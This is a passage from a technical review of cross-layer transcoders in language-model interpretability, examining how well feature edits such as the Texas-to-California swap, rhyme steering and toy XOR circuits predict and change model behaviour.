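Suppressing Texas without adding anything lowered the probability of "Austin" to 6%, and no other continuation got more than 11%. Suppressing Dallas left the model naming state capitals, much as one would expect if the prompt hadn't identified the city. Both edits removed the right answer, but the Dallas edit looks more like removing a concept.

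Another case study in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows that the choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layers. Haiku had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break as candidates for the final word. The researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem. With this edit, 73% of 500 sampled second lines ended in "green", and the model changed the earlier words to lead up to it. Without the edit, 34% ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit".

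The same kind of edit had no effect on the final word when it was made at other tokens. Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. In the others, either the model did not plan ahead or the CLT had no feature for the planned word, so there would be no planned-word feature to edit.

### Why researchers edit groups of features

Most of these edits changed several features at once. Ameisen and colleagues call such a group a supernode and build it by hand from features that play a similar role on the prompt. For the acronym, they grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. All three promote the initial D, which is the only part of the word that matters for this prompt.

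The Michael Jordan group is broader. In Ameisen and colleagues' published graph, one basketball feature receives input from eleven features in this group, which read at layers 1 to 4. Some respond to the full name, some to the surname alone and some to other famous Michaels. Several also respond to unrelated things, and one is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Including that feature does little harm on a prompt about basketball, but clamping the whole group on every prompt would also change how the model handles "synergy".

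A CLT can merge copies of a feature that repeat across layers, but the editor still has to collect the features that represent different aspects of the concept. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this by clustering features with similar decoders or similar connections in the graph, but found no method that produced all the groups they needed.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether one feature can cover a simple concept. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. In their smallest dictionary for Haiku, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

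Ablating the feature from the small dictionary would therefore leave six of the twelve prompts unchanged, while ablating a typical feature from the large one would leave ten or eleven unchanged. A larger dictionary captures more of what the model does, but it also tends to divide concepts into more specific features. This is called feature splitting, and it also happens in per-layer dictionaries. Writing to many layers doesn't solve the problem, because the concept is split across contexts rather than layers.

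For some concepts, a single feature is impossible at the first step of the computation. Consider a feature that should be active whenever two numbers add up to 5. Before its threshold, a feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, so its input $p$ must satisfy

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku's CLT handles this in two steps. Features for particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, feed a later feature for sums ending in 5. An editor can ablate only the later feature, but some information about the last digit still reaches the output because the pair features also promote the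 answer directly.

Researchers can also easily choose the wrong feature. Ameisen and colleagues looked at ordinary text examples and at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented "6 plus 9". They discovered the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but no complete list of inputs exists for a concept like refusal.

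A May 2026 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, describes two features for the colour green. One mainly promotes the word "green", but its connections to later features suggest that it represents green as a colour code. Steering it negatively changed the model's answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue. The other feature connects to colour names in several languages, and the article predicts that only this one could change the answer to a question about the colour of grass. An editor who relied on the words a feature promotes could easily remove the wrong feature.

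### Why zero is often not enough

Researchers usually set features to negative values, although setting them to zero would remove the concept if the group of features contained all of it. Ameisen and colleagues used −1 times the original activation for most of the acronym edits. At that strength, suppressing the features that put an A in the second place had only a minor effect on the answer, but the effect became visible at −5. To test which layers matter most, they steered the "Analytics" features negatively at a strength of 10. The Texas edits used −2, and the rhyme edits used −10 to −15.

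Ameisen and colleagues' general explanation is that the edits capture only part of the model's mechanism, even when the features play the roles shown in the graph. Group size is one factor. They point out that the group for a second-place A has only one feature, while the group for a first-place D has six. The single feature also acts mostly through other features, so its influence on the answer is indirect. Constrained patching contributes too, because it changes only what a feature writes up to the chosen last layer.

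A simple calculation shows how quickly the required strength grows. Suppose the edited features account for a share $g$ of a concept's effect, and the editor multiplies their activation by $M$. The amount of the effect left is

$$1 - g + gM, \qquad\text{which is zero at}\qquad M = 1 - \frac{1}{g}.$$

To cancel the concept's effect, the editor needs $M = -1$ if the group accounts for half of the effect, $M = -2$ if it accounts for a third, and $M = -5$ if it accounts for a sixth. On this reading, the strengths that researchers used would mean that their groups often accounted for half of the effect or less. The real shares may be different, since the model's answer can change before the effect reaches zero, or may change only once the effect is well below zero.

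The calculation also assumes that everything acts along one direction. If the part of the concept that the editor missed has a different direction, pushing the edited features further negative doesn't remove it. The model keeps that part in full, along with a large negative amount of the part the editor found. This combination may be why Haiku answered 98 so confidently.

Negative steering also worked best in Read's single-site crosscoder edits, so it is not specific to CLTs. But needing it weakens the case for cross-layer features in particular, because their main expected advantage is that one feature contains what a per-layer stack would divide among many layers. If one feature did contain all of that, and the edit covered every layer the feature writes to, setting it to zero should usually be enough.

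### Switching languages with openly released CLTs

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained large CLTs on its own models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* provides an outside test on small models. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and released the models and their CLTs. They also studied Llama 3.2 1B for comparison.

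In the middle layers, the features were mostly shared between languages. In layers near the end, a few features each responded to a single language and were active on 50–100% of its tokens. The edit set these features to zero for one language and added those of another, using their activations on a translation of the same prompt. One example was a sentence about the four seasons, in English, French and German.

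The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next words, but making it the top prediction typically required changing more features or trying a range of edit strengths. The paper concludes that such edits can "reliably shift" the output language. That claim is stronger than this result supports, unless it includes the extra tuning.

The experiment also makes little use of a CLT feature's ability to write to many layers. A feature that reads near the end of the model can write only to the few layers that remain, so editing it is close to the single-layer SAE edits in *Multilingual Steering by Design*. Because the language features are active on so many tokens, editing them affects nearly everything the model writes in that language. This is useful for replacing French with German throughout, but it would be a poor way to change one French word.

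The result partly conflicts with Antoun and colleagues' experiments on planted triggers, where removing French features at the final layer did not reduce the rate of French answers. However, Antoun and colleagues only removed features, while the multilingual study also added features of the target language. As with Texas, adding a specific alternative may be easier than removing a concept.

### How researchers chose the prompts and settings

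As a precaution, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring what the edits did, so they could not redraw a group to improve its result. However, they say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. They call these cases existence proofs and a biased sample. The Texas swap shows that such an edit can work, but we can't use it to estimate how often one would work on a new concept.

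Ameisen and colleagues describe two kinds of prompt on which the method fails. One is a request for malware with scrambled spelling, which the model refuses. On the scrambled words, the graph is almost entirely reconstruction error, so there are few features to edit. The other is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Three features seem to mark the correct option, and activating them on option C makes the model answer "C". But the answer depends on where the model attends, so freezing the attention patterns keeps the answer from changing. The procedure used in the other case studies would therefore have missed the effect of these features.

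Ameisen and colleagues usually kept the range of layers with the largest effect, which also made the edits more likely to succeed. They acknowledge that this is a coarse test, since their graphs predict what should happen for any feature at any layer. They ran the acronym, basketball and addition edits only with CLT features, so a stack of per-layer transcoders might have done as well with the same freedom to choose features, strengths and layers.

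The largest gap in the evidence concerns side effects. The researchers checked whether an edit disturbed other groups of features on the same prompt, and it often left them nearly unchanged. This is evidence that the edit was narrow on that prompt, but it doesn't show whether Haiku could still do arithmetic or write a coherent paragraph about Dallas with its Texas features held at −2 times their usual activation. A test on a single prompt would also have missed the MMLU losses that O'Brien and colleagues found.

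## Systematic tests of whether cross-layer edits have the predicted effects

In the case studies, researchers edited hand-picked groups of features on prompts where the method had worked. Ameisen and colleagues also tested every feature in the attribution graphs for a sample of prompts, to find out how often the original model responds to a change in a feature as the graph predicts.

### Ablating every feature in a graph

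The prediction comes from an influence score, which combines all the paths from one feature to another. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection in the graph and scale the connections into each feature so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence scores are

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

Here $N$ contains the direct connections, $N^2$ the two-step paths, and so on. Suppose feature B gets 60% of its input from feature A, and feature C gets 50% from B and 10% directly from A. Then A's influence on C is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

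Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, using constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two. They compared the influence scores with the relative changes in the activations of later features. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that a higher score always went with a larger effect. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a high score but no effect, or a low score but a large effect.

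They also measured how each ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities. The feature's influence score predicted this change best, followed by its direct connection to the output and then its activation.

These results show that the graph is a useful guide to which features matter, but they are weaker evidence that it predicts what an edit will do. A rank correlation doesn't measure how large the effects are, and this one doesn't measure their direction either, because influence scores have no sign and Ameisen and colleagues used the absolute value of each change. If an ablation strengthened a feature that the graph predicted it would weaken, the test could still count this as agreement. And if A excites C along one path and inhibits it along another, the two effects may cancel in the model but add together in the score, so even a perfect dictionary could have a correlation below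 1.

### Direct effects and knock-on effects

The correlation of 0.72 also includes many direct effects. Constrained patching confirms these almost by construction, so only the knock-on effects test whether the original model works as the graph describes.

This experiment ablated a feature that reads at layer $k$ while holding the MLP outputs at layers $k$, $k+1$ and $k+2$ at precomputed values. The ablation could affect features that read at layer $k+3$ or earlier only directly, because no MLP output before them could change in response. The influence score between the ablated feature and each of these features still includes the indirect paths that the procedure blocked.

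Knock-on effects could reach only features at layer $k+4$ or later, and for those features the ablation was incomplete because the ablated feature continued to write to the layers after $k+2$. If the later feature reads at layer $k+8$, for example, the edit removed only three of the eight decoder vectors that reach it. Ameisen and colleagues give one correlation for all pairs, so we can't tell how well the graph predicts knock-on effects by themselves.

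Another experiment shows how easily predictions of direct effects pass such tests. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from SAE features and estimates each connection with a first-order approximation, which assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change. In 36,000 interventions, the researchers added a vector of length 1 along one feature's decoder direction and measured the change in another feature's input. Agreement with the graph averaged about 100% and was at least 95% on every graph. But they tested only the 40 strongest connections between layers in each graph, and a vector of length 1 is probably a small change to the residual stream, whose effects a first-order approximation should predict well. The approximation may fail for larger changes, such as removing a whole concept.

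### Perturbing the original and the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues tested knock-on effects more directly with the local replacement model. This model keeps the reconstruction errors, attention patterns and normalisation factors from one prompt fixed, so it matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They froze the original's attention patterns too, made the same change to both models at one token, and compared how activations at later layers responded.

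They tried three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, and altering an earlier feature. They consider the last closest to what happens in ordinary use. The replacement model is especially sensitive to encoder vectors, and a random direction may affect parts of the activation space that the model hardly uses.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two models' responses was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. In a more detailed breakdown for the largest dictionary, the cosine was around 0.6 to 0.8. If $c$ is the cosine and $r$ is the length of the replacement model's response divided by the length of the original's, the normalised error is

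$$1 + r^2 - 2rc .$$

With $c = 0.8$ and responses of equal length, the error is exactly 0.4. The two averages are therefore consistent with responses that are about the right size but differ in direction by roughly 37 degrees. Predicting no response would give an error of 1, so the replacement model is well worth using at this distance.

The discrepancies compound in layers farther from the change. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, but its size can become badly wrong. If the cosine stayed at 0.8 and the replacement model's response were twice as long as the original's, the error would be 1.8, which is worse than predicting no response. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers after it.

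Larger dictionaries had worse errors in size and slightly worse errors in direction, even though they reconstruct the model's activations better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation explains much of the problem with size. The original model recalculates its normalisation factors when its activations change, which limits how far a large response can grow, while the local replacement model keeps the old factors. This could explain why the sizes diverge, but it doesn't obviously explain why larger dictionaries do worse.

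These errors affect iterative patching directly, especially over a longer range of layers. They don't affect a constrained edit itself, but they affect any prediction of what it will do.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured a further problem with holding the reconstruction error constant. In 4,893 interventions on SAE features, the researchers compared two ways of predicting the later features' activations. One assumed that the same features would stay active, and the other predicted which features would switch on or off. Predicting the switches nearly doubled the average error and gave the better prediction in only 22% of cases. Even when the researchers inserted the later features' exact activations, some error remained, because the intervention had also changed the reconstruction error, which they had kept at its earlier value.

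### Per-layer transcoders on the same test

Ameisen and colleagues repeated the perturbation test with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Cosine similarities were broadly similar to those for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and PLTs had a lower normalised error one layer after the change. In the largest PLT replacement models, however, errors then built up slightly faster over several layers than with CLTs. To make this comparison fair, the researchers altered a feature at layer 5 and scaled each alteration so that it changed layer 6 by the same proportion.

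Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs accumulate error more slowly because their features write directly to distant layers, so an effect passes through fewer encoders and decoders, each of which can add error. CLTs had a modest advantage in predicting distant effects, but PLTs were at least as accurate for nearby ones. The test therefore gives little reason to expect a cross-layer edit to be more faithful than the same edit with a per-layer stack, although it did not compare complete edits of a concept.

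### How closely the dictionaries fit the models

CLTs have a clearer advantage on measures that don't involve editing. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLPs with transcoders, CLTs matched the original model's top prediction more often than PLTs with the same total number of features.

Agreement depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The 50% figure for Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT excludes every token that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested transcoder replacements on prompts from the tasks it studied, with 50 prompts for each stage of the task. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement's top prediction matched the original model's on 98.7% of these prompts. Because the prompts differed, the higher figure doesn't show that the dictionary was better.

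Two other measures describe how much of an attribution graph consists of features and how much consists of reconstruction error. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths containing only features. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each feature's input that does not come from error, with more weight given to features that influence the output more.

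In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both scores for CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They compared several ways of choosing which features are active. Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across the whole model, while Per-Layer TopK, which is also a CLT despite its name, keeps ten at each layer. Their JumpReLU version had 452 active features on average.

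| Model | Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score | Basis for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | CLT, 10 million features | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 | One example graph |
| 18-layer model | PLTs, 10 million features | – | 0.37 | 0.78 | One example graph |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT, 30 million features | 21.7% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Cross-Layer TopK | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 | Average of 100 prompts |
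| Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Per-Layer TopK | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 | Average of 100 prompts |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, JumpReLU | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 | Average of 100 prompts |

The scores for the 18-layer model come from a single prompt about telephone interviews with a patent examiner. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted averages over a larger set of prompts, and CLTs did better on these too. They describe switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders as the biggest improvement among the choices they compared.

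In the example graph, the two dictionaries have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Path length may explain this. If a share $p$ of the influence survives each step, a path of $n$ steps keeps $p^n$. With the completeness scores above and the average path lengths from the Copenhagen graphs, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, this gives

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 ,$$

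close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the CLT scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter, and only slightly because it explains more at each step. That helps an editor only if the original model takes the same short paths.

Other groups have found a smaller advantage for CLTs. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by five organisations, compared dictionaries on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs, even when the two had roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2, but the report describes the PLTs as "not dramatically worse".

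The averages also hide large differences between layers. Zhuo and colleagues found that Per-Layer TopK left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, so an edit there could leave a large part of a concept in the reconstruction error.

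### Why predicting the output is not enough

A dictionary can predict a model's output well without computing it the same way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained PLTs and CLTs to make the whole model's output match the original's, and replaced all four MLPs at once.

They ran this test in two versions. In the clean version, every encoder receives the original model's activations. In the error-propagating version, each encoder receives activations that the earlier replacements have already altered. A dictionary that computed the same function as each MLP should do about equally well in both.

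The PLTs did well only in the version of the test that matched their training. Those trained on clean activations raised the model's prediction loss by as little as 0.18 in the clean test, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could propagate. Those trained with propagating errors raised it by as little as 0.32 when errors could propagate and by about 1.6 to 2.2 in the clean test. CLTs showed the same pattern, and overall the loss increase was 3 to 20 times as large in the test that did not match training. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that dictionaries trained with propagating errors had partly learned to compensate for one another's mistakes.

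This matters for editing because an edit also changes the activations that later layers receive. A dictionary that depends on a particular pattern of errors could fail when someone removes a concept. The result may not fully apply to the CLTs in the case studies, because Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs to reconstruct every layer's MLP output, partly in the hope of preventing such shortcuts.

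In a smaller experiment on GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that better output prediction does not always improve the attribution graph. They fine-tuned per-layer transcoders with an extra linear connection from input to output. This reduced the divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also slightly lowered the graph's replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

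*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested more directly whether transcoders respond to changes as the original MLPs do. It compared their Jacobians, matrices that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely matched single neurons in the MLP. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

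This figure is much lower than Ameisen and colleagues' 0.8, but a Jacobian covers every possible input direction, including many that the model may rarely use, while Ameisen and colleagues measured the response to particular changes. The low figure still suggests that a transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's usual outputs but fail to predict how they would change when its input changes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across models and layers. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation. But a concept that several layers compute together might not resemble any single neuron either. They did not test these CLTs with edits.

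### The same edit with different open CLTs

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested edits directly by applying the rhyme-planning experiment to open models and open CLTs, using the same steering procedure throughout. It measured how many times more likely the edit made the substitute word. The best result varied by more than six orders of magnitude between CLTs. The paper attributes this variation to the CLTs' dictionaries because the ranking depended on the CLT, not the model.

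With one publicly released family of CLTs, the edit made the substitute word $10^5$ to $10^7$ times more likely and raised its probability to between 0.48 and 0.85. With another family, trained for Qwen3 models, the edit made the word 3.8 to 157 times more likely, and its probability never exceeded 0.000005. A separate CLT, still in development, increased the probability by a factor of 33,860, but only to 0.009.

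A failed edit may therefore be due to a poor dictionary rather than the model lacking the concept. Even a large relative effect can be too small to change what the model writes, so *Planning or Improvisation?* recommends reporting the probability before and after the edit, along with a measure of the model's behaviour.

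## Tests against circuits whose steps are known

An edit with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also fail because the dictionary has no feature for a step in the model's computation. CLT features write to many layers, so training can merge an intermediate concept into earlier features. Nobody has a complete list of the steps in an ordinary language model, so researchers have checked dictionaries against small models whose weights they set by hand and a few mechanisms that earlier work had already traced.

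### One feature in place of seven

Ameisen and colleagues name two benefits of merging the chain of seven Copenhagen features into features at layer 1. Researchers don't have to find and group the repeated features themselves, and the chain is less likely to break. If a PLT dictionary lacks one feature in the chain, anyone tracing back from the answer can't follow the chain past that layer. For example, if each feature had an independent 90% chance of being in the dictionary, a chain of seven would be complete only 48% of the time.

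The CLT's causal structure may differ from the model's, as it does if the model contains the loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Removing Denmark should then weaken Copenhagen at later layers, even if the editor wants to keep it, because Copenhagen loses Denmark's support. The CLT graph does not show this effect.

Merging copies of one concept hides how the layers built it up, but the concept still has a feature. Merging different concepts would be worse, because if Copenhagen features wrote the Denmark concept directly to later layers, the CLT might have no Denmark feature.

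### A circuit with two steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that this can happen. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons, two for each pair:

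$$x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad x_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad x_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for $c$ and $d$ with $x_3$ and $x_4$. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines these results:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 1).$$

It outputs 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

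The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight layer-1 features and no layer-2 features. Four of the eight each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the intermediate results and the final answer together. The other four activate when a pair is equal and cancel the corresponding outputs.

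The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is therefore a lookup table from inputs to answers. In the model, layer 2 computes the answer from layer 1's output, and cutting that link removes the answer. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) can't skip this step, because its layer-1 features write only to layer 1. The PLTs trained for comparison also reconstructed everything perfectly, and their layer-2 features read only the four intermediate values.

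### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

The CLT's sparsity penalty is reduced for a feature that writes to several layers, even when the feature writes a different concept to each. The penalty depends only on the lengths of the decoder vectors, not their directions, so a feature that writes Copenhagen to two layers incurs the same penalty as one that writes Copenhagen to the first and an equally long Denmark vector to the second.

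Sharing one feature across layers lowers the penalty by an amount that depends on how strongly the feature writes. The strength of the write at each of two layers is $s = \gamma z \|d\|$. In units of $\lambda$, two separate features add $2\tanh(s)$ to the penalty, and one shared feature adds $\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,s)$. The last column shows a change the researchers suggest, which is to sum the lengths of the decoder vectors instead of treating them as one long vector.

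| Strength $s$ at each layer | Two features | One feature, usual penalty | One feature, summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some CLTs have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features. In those CLTs, an extra decoder vector doesn't count toward that number.

A shallow shortcut usually needs more features than a step-by-step computation, which should discourage it. But the researchers argue that the early features must be active anyway to reconstruct the early layers, so having them also write to later layers requires few extra features.

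Their toy model only partly supports this argument. The trained CLT averages two active features per input, while the model averages 1.25 active neurons, so the shortcut is less sparse than the circuit it replaces. This may be because the researchers standardised the outputs before training. An inactive neuron's value is then no longer zero, and the CLT may need an active feature to reproduce it. The experiment shows that a CLT can skip a step, but not that the penalty causes this.

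### What a skipped step does to an edit

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, both pairs differ and the answer is 1. The CLT has one active feature on this input. For simplicity, we ignore the standardisation and assume that this feature writes 1 for each of the two intermediate results and for the answer. An editor wants to remove the fact that $a$ and $b$ differ.

| Edit | $a$ and $b$ differ | $c$ and $d$ differ | Answer |
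|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the first fact from the model itself | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate the CLT feature with constrained patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract both decoder vectors during the forward pass | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Subtract only the layer-2 decoder vector | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Constrained patching gives the right answer, so a test of the output alone would count it as a success. But it also removes the fact that $c$ and $d$ differ, which any later layer might use. An edit to the CLT's features can't remove one fact without the other, because the CLT has no separate feature for either. Subtracting both vectors during the forward pass double-counts, as in the earlier two-layer example.

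A skipped step can also change how editing a concept affects the conclusions drawn from it. If Denmark has its own feature, constrained patching can remove Copenhagen without removing Denmark. If the CLT's Copenhagen feature also represents Denmark, the same edit removes both. Removing both is closer to a faithful edit when the model inferred Denmark only from Copenhagen. If the prompt also mentions the Danish parliament, a faithful edit would keep Denmark, so the CLT edit removes too much.

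A more basic problem for an editor who wants to change only the intermediate concept is that the CLT may have no features for it. Replacing Texas with California, for example, requires features for Texas. That swap worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so CLTs don't skip every intermediate step. But the direct link from Dallas to Austin in the same graph could mean either that the model memorised this association or that the CLT skipped Texas along that path.

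### Signs of skipped steps in larger models

If CLTs move later computation into early features, early layers should have more active features than later ones. The researchers checked this by training a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had a similar number at every layer. The researchers trained all the PLTs jointly, with one summed loss, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

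They also compared a public CLT for Gemma 2 2B with public per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for the same model, on several dozen prompts. With the CLT, nearly all of the positive contribution to the model's top prediction came from features at the first two layers. With the PLTs, the contribution grew roughly in step with depth. The CLT and PLTs came from different projects, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

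Neither result distinguishes skipped steps from harmless merging. If a concept appears at layer 1 and persists unchanged to layer 10, a CLT should represent it with one early feature, and everything that feature writes to later layers counts towards layer 1. Later layers would then have fewer active features even if the CLT had kept every distinct step. The researchers acknowledge that a persistent feature can look identical to a shortcut.

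The pattern is also weaker in a larger model. In Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer TopK dictionary for Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features peaks at 14.4 in layer 16 of 36, roughly where reconstruction is hardest. Their JumpReLU CLT peaks at the same layer. But some early layers have more active features than their difficulty would suggest, such as layer 3 with 13.8, and the last layer has only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation, that early features can write to all later layers with little downside. The CLT design therefore does not always produce a heavily loaded first layer.

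### A grammar feature missing from a CLT

The researchers' most concrete example from a real language model is the text of the MIT licence, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". This text probably appears many times in the model's training data, so the model may have memorised the word. The prediction may also rely on general grammatical patterns, since the list consists of present-tense verbs.

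In the per-layer graph, one group of late features promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". Another group, the grammar features, is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. To test whether the grammar features are general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with such lists and 20 without. The features were active where expected on 11 of the first 20 and on none of the others. Steering the grammar features at −0.7 times their activation changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same edit also moved the prediction from the present tense to words like "publishing" and "licensing".

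The researchers could not find a counterpart to these grammar features in the CLT. Its graph has a feature that promotes "sell", but this feature connects mainly to features at the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. Someone reading only the CLT graph would find no feature for changing the tense and would conclude that the model had memorised the text.

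One reader objected that the CLT may just have missed a middle-layer feature. The researchers replied that they expect CLTs to miss middle-layer features, and that they were working on more examples. One case isn't enough to settle this, since any dictionary of limited size will miss some features. *Planning or Improvisation?* also found that results with open CLTs vary enormously from one dictionary to another, so the gap might disappear in a better CLT. The steering result shows that the PLT features can control something real in the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on them to finish the memorised text. The researchers accept that the CLT's account of that text could be correct.

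### Known neurons in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small allows another check, because researchers had worked out how it handles one task before CLTs existed. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. They had found neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it, whatever the starting year is.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with 49,152 features per layer on the same model. It found relevant features without the laborious experiments the original work needed, but many of these features behaved differently from the neurons. One feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and another only when it was exactly 1711. The feature that most strongly promoted "18" favoured numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. One influential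 feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task.

Ablating the feature for 1711 would change nothing for a war that began in 1745, although the model's own neurons handle both years. Goodfire selected all its features from the 1711 prompt, which favours narrow features. It suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Goodfire measured what the features write but did not ablate them, so their effect in the model remains untested.

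In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues say that this narrowness probably comes from the training objective of sparse transcoders. They describe a related mismatch when models add numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show a set of lookup tables for particular pairs of digits. So a dictionary can reproduce the answer to each sum and still divide the computation into steps that the model doesn't take.

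### Out-of-distribution tests and changes to training

One reader of the toy-model study asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original model disagree, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but considered it too weak as a definition of faithfulness. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly using different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication.

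A simple calculation shows how uninformative such tests can be. The final answer can also be written as a lookup table with four terms, one for each combination of signs:

$$\hat y = \sum_{\pm,\pm} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big).$$

This agrees with the model on the 16 training inputs and on every input whose four values all lie between −1 and 1. The two can disagree only when a value is outside that range. For example, when $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d$, the model outputs 1 and the table outputs 0. The trained CLT has different features and may disagree with the model at smaller values, but fractional inputs alone don't guarantee a disagreement.

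An edit exposes the difference. If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, setting $x_1$ to zero between the layers changes the model's answer from 1 to 0. The table reads only the original inputs, so it still predicts 1. For an editor, this removes much of the disagreement over definitions, because an edit is a new situation whose outcome the dictionary has to predict.

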